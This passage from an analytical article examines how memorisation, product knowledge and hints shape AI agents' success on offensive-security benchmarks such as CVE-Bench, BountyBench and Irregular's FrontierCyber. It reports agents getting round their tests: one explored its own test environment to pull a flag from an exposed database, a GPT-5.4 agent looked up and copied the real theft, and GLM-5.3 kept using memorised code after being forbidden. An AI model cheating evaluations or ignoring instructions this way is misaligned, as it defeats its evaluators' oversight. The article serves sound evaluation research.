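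Ten models, with up to eight attempts each, together exploited 207 of the 405 contracts, or 51%. The researchers also looked separately at contracts that were exploited in the real world after the models' cutoffs. There were 34 of these, according to the news site CyberInsider, and Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19, or 56%. That leaves at most 188 successes among the 371 older contracts, or about 51%. The agents did slightly better on the newer contracts, but the margin of error is around 17 points. The combined totals may also hide some recall. A contract counts as exploited once any model succeeds in any attempt, so a model that remembered the answer would add nothing to the total if another had worked it out.

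This study also shows how much the cutoff date can affect the size of the test. OODA Loop's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* quotes a version of the announcement with a single cutoff of March 2025. The current version gives a cutoff three months later, in June, for Opus 4.5, which reduces that model's test from 34 contracts to 20. Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of the 20 (65%).

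Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that public accounts of the thefts could still have reached the training data. They therefore ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 contracts that had gone live between April and October 2025 and had no known flaws. Both agents found two zero-days and exploited them in simulated thefts worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's run cost $3,476. One flaw was a missing keyword that would have made a function read-only, and the other was a missing check on who could collect fees. Mistakes like these occur in all kinds of software, so knowing attack techniques and reading the source code may have been enough to find them.

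These contracts are closer to unfamiliar targets than anything in CyberGym, because the programs themselves were newer than the models' stated cutoffs. But all of them follow ERC-20, a very common standard for digital tokens, and a developer may copy much of a new contract from older ones. Nobody knows how many of the 2,849 contracts had a flaw worth exploiting, so the two finds can't be converted into a success rate.

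### Flaws planted in well-known code

Evaluators can also make new flaws instead of waiting for others to disclose them. DARPA, the US defence research agency, did this for its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on projects that included cURL, the network analyser Wireshark and the Linux component systemd. The systems combined language models with conventional testing tools.

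DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives lower percentages, 77% and 61%, because the organisers first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the total to 63.

*SoK*, a study of the competition (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), reports that the organisers wrote most of the flaws by hand to avoid contamination, but modelled them on past flaws. No model could have read about the planted versions, but one that remembered the originals might still have had a good idea of what to look for. It might also have noticed where the code differed from the version it had learned, a shortcut that would not work for natural flaws. Five of the seven teams also arrived with test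 inputs gathered from public databases, which they matched to the software during the competition, so some of their product knowledge was stored in files rather than in a model.

The 86% doesn't measure the language models' contribution, because an ordinary fuzzer found 34 of the 63 planted flaws without one when Zhang and colleagues ran it under laboratory conditions. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. The teams therefore found at least 20 flaws that the fuzzer missed. The final shows that automated systems can find new flaws in familiar projects, but it included no unfamiliar projects for comparison.

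*Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested a defensive skill on recent code. Programs that scan source code for flaws raise many false alarms, and the agent had to decide which alerts were real. The test used 50 alerts from five OSS-Fuzz projects, including the media player mpv. The code dated from just before security repairs made in early 2026, 10 to 12 months after the training cutoff of the model tested, Claude Sonnet 4. The agent correctly dismissed 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real problems. Its F1 score, which combines the share of false alarms it caught with the share of its dismissals that were right, was 95.5%.

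That is a strong result, but for a different task from exploitation. There is also no matching set of older alerts to compare it with. The dates are those of the repairs, while the alerts came from scanning each whole project, and most of that code may be years old. The model had probably seen much of it during training, though not the verdicts on the alerts.

Although the agent was probably familiar with the project, it could not rely on memory alone. When Xiong and Zhang stopped it from opening other files in the project, its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%, and it reached no verdict on 26 alerts that it had previously judged correctly. In one case, it needed a second mpv file to confirm what type of number a calculation used.

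### Why a null result says little about familiarity

Splitting flaws by disclosure date shows whether the model's training data could have described them, but not how familiar the model is with the software. The model is equally familiar with FFmpeg whether a flaw in it was disclosed before or after the cutoff.

The advantage from familiarity, S₁ − S₀, makes this easier to see when divided in two. Write Sₚ for the agent's chance of success when the model knows the product but has no memory of the flaw. Then:

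S₁ − S₀ = (S₁ − Sₚ) + (Sₚ − S₀)

The first term on the right is the contribution of instance recall, and the second is that of product knowledge. A perfect cutoff comparison, with exact dates and flaws of equal difficulty, would measure only the first term. In an invented example, an agent succeeds against 40% of old flaws in Larch and 38% of new ones, but would have managed only 15% if the model had never learned anything about Larch. The cutoff comparison would show a difference of 2 points, well within the noise, even though familiarity raised the agent's success rate on old flaws by 25 points.

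Newly discovered flaws are often in old code. While testing agents on known vulnerabilities, CyberGym also found nine zero-days, which had been in the software for an average of at least 969 days. A model trained during that time may have read the faulty lines, along with years of discussion of the code around them, even though nobody had yet pointed out the mistake.

The CyberGym and SEC-bench results are evidence against the specific worry that agents score well on public benchmarks mainly because they remember the answers. The evidence from CyberGym is moderate and applies to the models it tested, and SEC-bench adds very little.

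## Tests that look for recall directly or disguise the target

Comparing flaws from before and after a training cutoff requires many new flaws and can't detect product knowledge. Researchers can also test what a model already knows by asking it for something it could only produce from memory, or by disguising a familiar program and checking whether the agent does worse. Another method is to read the record of an attack for signs that the agent recognised its target.

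### Asking for what only memory could supply

A memory probe withholds everything that would let the model work out the answer. In *VEX-BENCH*, Shi, Tsien and colleagues (2026) used one to check their own benchmark of 75 cases, in which an agent must decide whether a known vulnerability in a component really exposes the project that uses it. The cases come from public pull requests (proposed code changes with a description and discussion attached), which models may have seen in training. The researchers chose 19 of these pull requests that people, not bots, had written before the training cutoffs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked both models to continue the text of each one without tools or web access.

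Of the 38 answers, 31 did not match the original text, and six, all from GPT-5.5, were refusals or blanks. The remaining answer matched for ten tokens, but only because the text repeated its title, which the prompt had included.

This test is small and sets a strict standard for memory. If Opus 4.6 could complete 15% of such texts, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing none of the 19. A model may also have learned what a pull request was about without being able to reproduce its wording. The results of Carlini and colleagues suggest that a completion may fail simply because the prompt was too short.

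The way Shi and colleagues built the benchmark is better evidence against contamination. Security experts worked out the answers, which were not public. The researchers also read the pull requests behind all 75 cases. Only three discussed whether the flaw was exploitable, and none gave the benchmark's answer.

That rules out recall of the answers, but not product knowledge. The projects come from the 100 most popular GitHub repositories with permissive licences, and each flaw has a CVE number. Opus 4.6 correctly judged whether the project was affected 88% of the time and GPT-5.5 89%, compared with 71% for always answering "not affected". Prior knowledge of the projects and web searches during the task may each have contributed to these results, but the probe can't show how much.

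Besides the recent alerts from OSS-Fuzz projects, Xiong and Zhang's study of false alarms used the OWASP Benchmark, a public set of 2,740 small Java programs for testing security scanners. About half of the programs contain a flaw. To test recall with even less information, the researchers gave three models only a program's identifier, such as BenchmarkTest00171, and asked whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%.

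Guessing would produce these scores. Because 51.6% of the programs are vulnerable, a model that always answered "vulnerable" would match Claude's score exactly. A model that remembered 10% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 55%. If the researchers asked about every program, the margin of error is about 2 points, small enough for the probe to have detected even that much memory of the answer key.

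However, an arbitrary number is a poor cue for recall. In the main experiment, the models saw the code itself, which might have prompted more. They might also have learned patterns in the benchmark. Many of its harmless programs contain a branch that appears to depend on user input but always goes the same way. A model that had learned to expect such branches would have an advantage without remembering the answer for any particular program.

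A probe can also grade how much a model remembers. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes one for SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of repairs to public Python projects. Experts split each bug report into pieces, ordered from general to specific. The model starts with the task's identifier and a few of these pieces, and receives more in each round. It never sees the project's files, the official repair or the tests. The researchers then sort the evidence of recall into four levels:

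- nothing valid
- the names of the affected files or functions
- the logic of the repair
- actual lines from the repair, or details of its tests

Only the last level is clear evidence of instance recall. A developer who has worked on a web framework for years could probably name the file responsible for a login bug without having seen the report, and a model with good product knowledge could do the same. The evidence also weakens with each round, because a detailed report may be enough to work out the repair.

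Comparison groups would help to separate these explanations. For bugs reported after the training cutoff in the same projects, the model can have product knowledge but no memory of the report. For bugs in projects it has barely seen, it should have neither. Suppose a model names the right file for 70% of the benchmark's bugs, 60% of newer bugs in the same projects and 25% of bugs in obscure projects. If the three groups are equally difficult, instance recall is worth about 10 percentage points and product knowledge about 35. (These figures are invented.)

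Passing a well-designed probe is much more informative than failing one. A model that produces the exact lines of a repair the probe didn't show it almost certainly learned them in training. A model that fails may still have the information stored, as Gemini-3-Pro did with many rare facts from Wikipedia. An agent that spends hours reading a program's files also gets many more cues that could help it recall that information than a model answering one question.

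### Disguising a familiar program

Researchers can also disguise the target to test whether an agent relies on memory during the task. They change how a program looks but keep the flaw, so an agent that depends on familiar names or remembered passages of code should do worse.

In *AgentXploit*, Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with open-source software for building and running AI agents, including LangChain and AutoGPT. Their benchmark contains 72 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from 12 such projects. An analysis agent reads the code and reports how an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, and an attack agent then tries to exploit the reported paths. Both agents run on GPT-5.1-Codex.

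For 20 of the vulnerabilities, the researchers renamed functions, classes and local variables, deleted the comments and moved the relevant file. They confirmed that each altered program still ran and that the known exploit still worked. They ran the analysis agent three times on each version. The agent found the correct route in 43 of 60 runs on the original code (71.7%) and 41 of 60 on the disguised code (68.3%). The outcomes matched in 54 of the 60 pairs of runs. The agent succeeded only on the original code in four pairs and only on the disguised code in two.

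If all 60 pairs were independent, the 95% margin of error on this 3-point drop would be about 8 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the runs cover only 20 different flaws. The results are therefore compatible with no effect or with a loss of more than 10 points. The test also stopped before any exploitation, although the system failed most often in the analysis stage, which accounted for 20 of the 29 failures in its initial run on the full benchmark.

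Liang and colleagues conclude that the agent depended little on names, comments and file locations in these cases. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the agent was unfamiliar with the software. The disguise didn't change the program's dependencies, its outside interface or how data moves through it. LangChain with new function names is still organised like LangChain, and a model may recognise it from its structure alone. Asking the agent to name the project afterwards would show whether the disguise had worked. Even if it had, the agent could still use general knowledge of how such projects usually fail.

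In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of disguises on capture-the-flag challenges. They took 16 Python challenges from two public collections, Cybench and InterCode, and expanded each into 24 versions, including the original. All versions of a challenge behave identically and have the same solution. They tested nine models, four of them at two reasoning settings, and made five runs on every version with a limit of 200,000 tokens per run.

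| Version of the challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | at least 96% |
| Names changed | at least 96% |
| Unused functions added | 94% |
| Unused loops added | 89% |
| Unused loops, branches, functions and comments added | 64% |
| The same additions, with names changed | 56% |
| Code put through an obfuscator | 28% |

Changing names alone made almost no difference. Success fell sharply only when the researchers combined several kinds of useless code or used an obfuscator (a tool that makes code hard to read) that renamed everything, encrypted the text in the program and compressed the result. The agents used many more tools on the combined versions, for example to search for security-related words and read the surrounding code, and prior knowledge did not replace this extra work at run time.

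The drop for obfuscated code is evidence against one kind of instance recall, in which an agent recalls the flag after reading only the task description. The flag is the same in every version, so such an agent would not need to read the program. If most of the successes had come from this kind of recall, obfuscation should have reduced them by much less than two-thirds. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might have needed to see the original code to recall the flag.

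The choice of challenges limits what the small effect of renaming can show. Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that earlier models could solve reliably, because they would have learned little from making an impossible task harder. An agent that can easily solve a short puzzle by reading it doesn't need to remember anything. Familiar names might matter more in a program with half a million lines, where the agent has to decide where to look. Earlier models almost never solved 17 of the 38 Python challenges in the two collections within the token limit, so the study left them out. Although the collections are public, whatever those models had learned about these 17 challenges in training was not enough to solve them reliably.

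Even a large drop after a disguise would not prove recall. Good names and comments help any reader, including one who has never seen the program. In the versions with useless code added, changing the names lowered success by another 8 points, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. That may simply be because meaningful names help an agent tell the real code from the padding. To isolate the effect of familiarity, researchers would have to disguise unfamiliar code in the same way and compare the losses:

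loss due to familiarity = (loss on familiar code) − (loss on unfamiliar code)

Suppose new names reduce an agent's success from 60% to 45% on Larch, the fictional web framework, and from 40% to 30% on the ferry company's own code. The 10-point loss on the company's code shows how much the names help any reader, so only 5 of the 15 points lost on Larch would come from familiarity. Neither of these studies included unfamiliar code for comparison, so their results give only a rough idea of how much agents depend on remembered names.

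### Reading transcripts for signs of recall

The crudest way to use transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did during a task, is to search them for admissions of recall. Xiong and Zhang searched 15,636 transcripts from the OWASP test for phrases such as "training data" and "I've seen this before", and found no agent claiming to have seen the benchmark before. This is weak evidence against recall, because nobody had asked the agents where their knowledge came from, and a model can use a remembered fact without saying so.

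Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, looked instead at how agents built their attacks. They tested nine models on 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. V8 is familiar software with public source code and several layers of protection. The agents received the code, a short description of the flaw and the official fix, and had up to 300 turns. The researchers measured progress on a scale of 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

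In the main test, Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on 18 of the 41 flaws in at least one of three runs. None of the eight publicly available models reached it on any flaw, although GPT-5.5 did so once in a separate test with OpenAI's own command-line tool.

Public accounts of these flaws exist, so a model could have memorised an exploit. To make copying harder, the grading program ran each submission three times with different memory layouts and new secret values. It gave credit for the more advanced steps only if the exploit worked all three times. A later check found 429 submissions that contained fixed memory addresses, and none of those submissions earned credit. The addresses did not necessarily come from training data, because agents had guessed some and observed others earlier in the run.

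This protects against copied addresses better than against copied methods. A well-made exploit works out the addresses each time it runs, so a model that had memorised such an exploit could adapt it to the grading program and pass all three rounds. Lee and Brumley's statement that their grading does not reward memorisation is therefore too strong, though they do not claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

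The researchers saw technique-level recall in the transcripts. Agents read the repair, identified the faulty assumption and applied known ways of turning that class of flaw into control over memory, which the researchers compare to how a human expert works. Some of this recall is better described as product knowledge, because several capabilities on the scale involve manipulating V8's internal objects. An agent that can do this has learned how V8 is built as well as how memory errors work in general.

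Most models made limited progress despite such knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved at least one of the V8-specific capabilities on 16 flaws and Claude Opus 4.7 on 12. Neither got past the sandbox, which is meant to confine an attack to V8's own memory, on any flaw in the main test. Mythos Preview did so on 21 flaws with the same materials and number of turns. It may have remembered more about V8, but a difference in skill seems more likely to explain most of the gap.

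One of Mythos Preview's successes is especially hard to attribute to instance recall. The model used a route that Lee and the original exploit's author had discussed privately and rejected as too complicated to work reliably. Unless someone else had published that route, the model had no example to copy.

The clearest sign of product knowledge in a transcript comes from Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*. The two companies built ten websites with flaws modelled on real incidents, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on them in mid to late 2025. Every model solved the same nine of the ten sites. One site, modelled on a bank's, ran on Spring Boot, a popular framework for Java applications. An agent recognised the framework from the layout of a generic "page not found" message and the format of its timestamp. It went straight to a diagnostic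 feature that owners sometimes leave exposed, and obtained the flag after six steps.

In this run, familiarity seems to have replaced most of the exploration. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 23 steps on another site, where it first had to find and read the developer documentation. The two sites had different flaws, so the 17-step difference doesn't measure the value of familiarity. The agent might also have checked the same feature on any Java site, even without recognising Spring Boot. Rerunning the challenge with an error page that revealed nothing about the software would test this.

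Recognition also helped an agent cheat. After failing to break into one site, the agent explored its own test environment and recognised an open connection to a MySQL database. The evaluators had left the database exposed by mistake, and it contained the flag.

Agents did worse when there was nothing to recognise. One challenge had an upload folder open to the public, and agents missed it whenever their list of guessed folder names didn't include it. Another required searching the site owner's public code repositories for leaked passwords, which no agent did. Models have general knowledge of both kinds of security mistake, but nothing on the sites pointed to them.

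The same thing happened when Wiz Research and Irregular used an agent to investigate a real break-in. The cause was an exposed control page for RabbitMQ, a widely used messaging program, which still had its default password. The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour, mostly looking for a more sophisticated flaw, and never found the page. A human investigator found it in about five minutes. The models very probably knew RabbitMQ and its default settings, but that didn't help because the agent did not know the program was there. The comparison was uneven, however, because the agent started from three folders that an earlier search had turned up, while the human started over with a much broader search.

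## Experiments that change how much the agent is told

Disguising a familiar program shows how much worse an agent does when the target is harder to recognise. Researchers have also given agents extra information during the task and measured how much better they do. If this information can replace knowledge learned in training, a bespoke system's lack of a public record protects it only until an attacker learns something about it.

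### GPT-4 with and without the description

In the best-known early experiment, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent running GPT-4 on 15 known flaws in open-source software, including WordPress plugins, Python packages and the container tool runc. The agent could run commands and search the web, and had five attempts at each flaw. It exploited 13 (87%) when given a published description of the flaw, but only one (7%) without it. Nine other models exploited none, even with the descriptions.

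The 87% counts a flaw as exploited if any of the five attempts worked. The average attempt succeeded 40% of the time.

Instance recall probably explains little of this. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training cutoff, and the agent exploited nine of them. Web search is a bigger complication, because an agent that knows which flaw to look for can find other people's accounts of it. The description may therefore have led the agent to information that the description itself didn't contain.

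*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) criticises the study for covering few flaws and only one type of attack on each. Three of the GPT-4 study's four researchers also worked on *CVE-Bench*, so this is partly self-criticism. The sample also leaves out closed-source software and any flaw the researchers could not reproduce. Even so, 15 flaws are enough to show that the description mattered. A rough 95% interval for the gap runs from 46 to 91 percentage points.

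The description did more than tell the agent where to look. Without it, GPT-4 still identified the correct flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. With it, the agent failed on just two flaws in the whole set, so it must have exploited at least three of those same five. (The study also reports that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the flaws disclosed after its cutoff. That would be about six of the 11, more than the five it identified in total.)

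### Information in steps

Later benchmarks test agents at several levels of information. *CyberGym* has four, and the agent gets the source code at all of them. GPT-4.1 triggered the target flaw in 3.5% of tasks with no description of it and 9.4% with one. Its success rate was well above 9.4% when it also received a record of where the program had crashed, and when it received the official patch as well. The last level resembles the common situation in which a developer has published a patch but many users have not installed it.

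*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested eight agents on 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. People had earned rewards of $10 to $30,485 for these flaws. The agents were tested under four conditions: no information about the flaw, its CWE class, the class plus the title of the original report, and the full report. With no information, they succeeded on 0% to 12.5% of the flaws in up to three attempts. With the full report, they succeeded on 32.5% to 67.5%. An agent running GPT-4.1 found none of the flaws without information but exploited 55% of them with the full report.

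Knowing the flaw accounts for only part of that gain, because agents with the full report also received a program that checked their exploit, along with details such as the account they had to attack.

The CWE condition is especially useful here because naming a class of flaw gives the agent no information about the product, but prompts it to use its knowledge of techniques. Naming the class raised the total value of the flaws that the eight agents found from $9,700 to $18,705, although a few large rewards can make up most of a total like this. There are fewer than 1,000 CWE classes, so an agent with a large enough budget could work through the list without any hint. Zhang and colleagues similarly compare the hint to extra computation during the task.

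*CVE-Bench* contains 40 critical flaws in open-source web applications, all published within about six weeks in 2024. Agents running GPT-4o attacked a working copy of each application, both with and without the official description of the flaw. Zhu and colleagues call the setting without the description "zero-day", but the flaws were all public, and withholding a description from the agent does not remove any memory the model has of it.

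The results section gives top success rates of 13% without the description and 25% with it, though the introduction gives 13% for agents that had the description. AutoGPT, one of the three agent designs, did better over five attempts without the description because it was free to find easier flaws. In a payroll system, for example, it got in through the login form instead of the page named in the CVE record.

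Scoring rules complicate comparisons between results with and without a hint. *CVE-Bench* accepts any route to one of eight harmful outcomes, so an agent without a description can still score by finding another flaw. *CyberGym* counts only the target flaw, even if the agent finds a different one that is just as serious. Its 3.5% success rate without a description therefore understates how often the agent finds a flaw.

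### More attempts instead of a hint

The newest results on *CVE-Bench* come from Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberEvolver*, who ran a simple agent on four models: DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B. They also built a version that studies its failed attempts and rewrites its own instructions, tools and notes before trying again. These are the averages across the four models:

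| Agent | No description | With description | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agent, one attempt | 15% | 19% | 4 |
| Simple agent, any of 16 attempts | 17% | 31% | 14 |
| Self-revising agent, up to 16 attempts | 31% | 38% | 7 |

Repeating the simple agent's attempt 16 times added 2 points without a description and 12 points with one. The agent apparently kept failing in the same way when it did not know what to look for. The self-revising agent learned from its failures and, without a description, matched the simple agent's average with one.

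The gap first widened and then narrowed, as in the earlier worked example about token budgets and recall, but here it narrowed because the agent used its attempts better, not because it had more of them. Run-time learning also made up for the missing description, at least on average. The two agents may have solved different tasks, and with 40 tasks, each one changes a given model's score by 2.5 points.

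The GPT-4 agent may have lacked this ability to learn from failure. It took an average of 24 actions with the description and 21 without it, although the task was much harder without the description. Fang and colleagues suspect this was partly because GPT-4 could handle only a limited amount of text at once.

### Source code or only a running service

An outsider attacking a company's website can usually see only how it responds, which security testers call black-box access. Some of these benchmarks also provide the source code, which someone attacking a custom-built system would normally have to steal.

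| Test | What the agent can always use | No description | With description or report |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CyberGym*, GPT-4.1 | Source code and a program to run | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| BountyBench, eight agents | Source code and a running system | 0–12.5% | 32.5–67.5% |
| CVE-Bench, best results with GPT-4o | A running website | 13% | 25% |

Without a description, the agents with source code in BountyBench did no better than the best agent without source code in *CVE-Bench*. With a description or report, the BountyBench agents did much better. One explanation is that source code is most useful to an agent that knows where to look. The typical *CyberGym* project has more than 1,000 files and nearly 400,000 lines of code. In one successful run, the description named a function, and GPT-4.1 searched for that name, read the code around it and found a sample file in the project that it could adapt.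 The same description would have been much less useful to an agent that could not open the files.

The comparison is too loose to establish this. The benchmarks use different models and flaws, and a full reward report contains more than a short CVE description. None of the three runs the same agent on the same target with and without the code. Xiong and Zhang's study of false alarms comes closest to such a test. Its agent did far worse when it could not open other files, but it was judging alerts rather than attacking software.

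Black-box tests on open-source software have a further weakness, which is that the model may have read the code in training even though the agent cannot open it during the test. With a private website, the agent cannot open the code and the model has not read it. *CVE-Bench* scores may therefore overstate how well the same agents would do against custom-built websites with equally serious flaws.

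### What "no prior knowledge" meant in a test of 300 servers

The same issue affects a much larger black-box test from June 2026. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues ran 19 models against 300 servers. They gave the agents each server's network address and an instruction to take control of it, "without any target-specific prior knowledge". Success rates ranged from 10.7% for Qwen2.5-72B to 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, counting a server as taken if any of three attempts worked.

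The phrase means only that nobody told the agent what was running on the server, not that the model was unfamiliar with the software. Each server ran one vulnerable service, with one or three up-to-date services as distractions. The vulnerable services came from 25 free and open-source products, including Redis, Drupal, Samba and Apache's web server. All the flaws had CVE numbers, and 23 of the 30 numbers dated from 2022 or earlier. Luo and colleagues describe an attacker as using prior knowledge, experience or documentation to tell vulnerable services from secure ones.

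The test also has fewer independent cases than it seems to, because each of the 30 flaws is on ten servers. If an agent tends to succeed or fail on the same flaw wherever it appears, the 69% success rate is closer to 21 successes out of 30, with a margin of error of around 17 points.

Metasploit, a widely used toolkit that includes ready-made exploits, was another source of knowledge for the agents. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a stated training cutoff of January 2025 and had no web access, yet it exploited a flaw in the AI development tool Langflow that became public in April 2025. Luo and colleagues explain that the agent identified the service, then found and used an exploit for the flaw that was already in Metasploit.

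A comparison based on training cutoffs would correctly count this as success without recall. But the agent did not have to work out the flaw either, because Metasploit already contained an exploit for it. Real attackers also have Metasploit, so this is a realistic threat to anyone running an old version of Langflow. The result is much weaker evidence of danger to a company's own booking system, since Metasploit is very unlikely to contain an exploit for software that only one company uses.

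### When the agent can look up the real attack

Evaluators sometimes reveal the answer by accident through run-time leakage, in which information that should be unavailable reaches the agent during the task. Unlike contamination, this leakage can affect results for flaws disclosed after the training cutoff as easily as for older ones.

*Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, from a16z crypto, tested an agent running GPT-5.4 on 20 past thefts on the Ethereum blockchain in which attackers had manipulated a price that a smart contract relied on. The publisher invests in cryptocurrency businesses, so it has a commercial interest in how secure they appear. For each theft, the agent received the contract's address, access to its source code and a private copy of the blockchain from the relevant time. The instructions named the general type of flaw but not how it worked. An attack counted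 as a success if it made a simulated profit of more than $100.

The agent succeeded in 10 of the 20 cases. The researchers then found that it had used a service meant for fetching source code to look up later transactions, including the real theft, and had modelled its attack on them. When they blocked that access and reran the test, the agent succeeded in only two cases.

The second result also limits how much instance recall could have helped. All 20 thefts were already public, and GPT-5.4 may have seen accounts of some of them in training, but it turned whatever it remembered into a working attack in at most two cases. Having the real transaction to study helped far more than any memory of the theft.

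The researchers next gave the agent written guidance, based on the same 20 thefts, that covered every type of flaw in the test and how to investigate each one. The number of successes rose to 14. The researchers were testing the upper limit of the agent's performance, so the result does not predict how well it would do on new contracts.

According to a16z crypto, the agent correctly identified the flaw in the other six cases but could not turn it into a profitable attack. In one case it found the right strategy, but underestimated the profit and gave up. The agent persisted longer and succeeded more often after the researchers lowered the required profit from $10,000 to $100. Some failures therefore came from poor judgement about which plans were worth pursuing, and describing the flaw to the agent does not correct this.

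### What a hint can replace

In *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of supplied knowledge more systematically. They ran two agent systems, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 70 web flaws from public collections. The agent first had to identify the flaw. If it failed, the researchers told it which flaw was present before it attempted an exploit. They ran everything with and without a knowledge base that included tested examples of exploits.

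On average, the knowledge base raised the identification rate from 52% to 85% and the exploitation rate from 54% to 75%. These flaws were public, so the models had probably read about many of them in training. But without the knowledge base, agents that knew which flaw they faced still failed to exploit it almost half the time. The knowledge base evidently added a lot to what the models could recall.

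The benefit was less even in a second test of five agent systems on 50 of the flaws. Giving all five the same knowledge base brought their identification rates close together, at 84% to 90%, but their exploitation rates ranged from 62% to 90%.

These studies show that run-time knowledge can replace instance recall, since an agent that receives a detailed description, a worked example or a ready-made exploit does not need to remember one. They do not show whether run-time knowledge can also replace product knowledge, because almost all their targets were public software, which the agents may already have known.

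To see why, write S(*k*, *h*) for an agent's chance of success, where *k* is 1 if the model knows the product and 0 if it does not, and *h* is 1 if the agent receives a hint and 0 if it does not. These experiments mostly measure S(1,1) − S(1,0), the value of a hint about a familiar product. To find out whether a hint can replace familiarity, researchers would need to compare S(0,1) with S(1,0). The invented figures below describe two possible worlds:

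| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar product, in both worlds | 10% | 50% |
| Unfamiliar product, first world | 8% | 48% |
| Unfamiliar product, second world | 1% | 8% |

In the first world, familiarity hardly matters, and a hint more than makes up for not knowing the product. In the second, the hint helps little if the agent does not know the product. An evaluator who tested only familiar products would get the same 10% and 50% in both worlds.

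The earlier research on code libraries gives some reason to expect a result between the two. Giving models exact specifications for an unfamiliar library helped only modestly, and training them on examples of its use generally helped more. Training on examples may likewise help agents attack software more than specifications do.

A hint can also help an agent more than familiarity does. For example, someone might tell the agent that the ferry company's login page mishandles one kind of input. Years of public discussion about Larch would not reveal that if nobody had noticed the mistake. The hint is accurate and relevant because its author already knows the answer, whereas an agent relying on memory has to work out which of the things it knows about Larch applies.

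But the hint covers only one mistake. If the first attack fails, or if getting past the login page leads only to another access restriction, an agent that knows Larch has other places to try and some idea of how they usually behave, while an agent with only the hint has to start investigating.

An agent may also fail to use what it finds. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems on three public practice targets. The older system ran Kimi K2.5 and worked with a human operator, while the newer one ran Claude Opus 4.8 autonomously. The older system never finished two of the targets. In the stalled runs that the researchers could review, it had gathered evidence of a way forward but never turned it into a specific plan of attack. The newer system solved all three. It may have learned about the targets in training, since they are public, but it may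 also be better at planning.

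## Attacks on real products with no planted flaw

Planted flaws, like those in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, can be easier to find for a model that remembers the original code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes a test in which Irregular added flaws to open-source code and asked Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory.

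Memory was not decisive in all of these runs. Sometimes it gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. But GLM-5.3's product knowledge was detailed enough to help expose the planted flaws, even though the model could not have read about them and so had no instance recall of them. Blocking web access does not stop a model from using what it has memorised. In separate tests, the model kept reproducing memorised code after Irregular had explicitly forbidden it.

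Evaluators can close this shortcut by testing agents on products as their makers released them, although they then have no answer key.

### How FrontierCyber works

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests agents on real products with no planted flaw. The targets include phones, routers, databases and common software such as FFmpeg, PostgreSQL and Redis, with their normal defences in place wherever the test setup allows. The agent gets a goal, such as reading a phone's contacts, and a starting point, such as control of a web page that the phone opens. It gets no hint about where a flaw might be, and Irregular itself doesn't know of a solution.

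The hidden marker that proves success is the same for every model and every route an agent might take. Irregular also places markers along the way to detect partial progress. For example, it installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which apps are on the phone, so if an agent that controls only the browser mentions that name in its reasoning, the agent has probably got past a protection, even if it doesn't reach the goal.

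Because these challenges have no known solution, Irregular has to predict how hard each one will be. Besides the properties mentioned earlier, such as past scrutiny and the strength of the protections, it considers the programming language, how often people have found flaws in the product, and how many steps an attack is likely to need. It then sorts the challenges into four bands: Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. For a phone, it starts with the score of the most similar software, such as a browser, and adjusts that score for the attack's goal, its entry point and the device's settings.

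Real products also change from week to week, so Irregular ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot that fixes the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules. The snapshot still becomes easier to attack as people publish the flaws in it. A later model's training data might describe a flaw that was a zero-day when Irregular took the snapshot, so Irregular compares models only on the same snapshot and at the same time.

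OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%) in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In a later comparison, it solved 34 of 226 (15%). Different challenges, a different harness or luck could each explain the increase without any change in the model.

### The September 2026 results

That later comparison, in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, set Sol against its more capable successor on the same snapshot:

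| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
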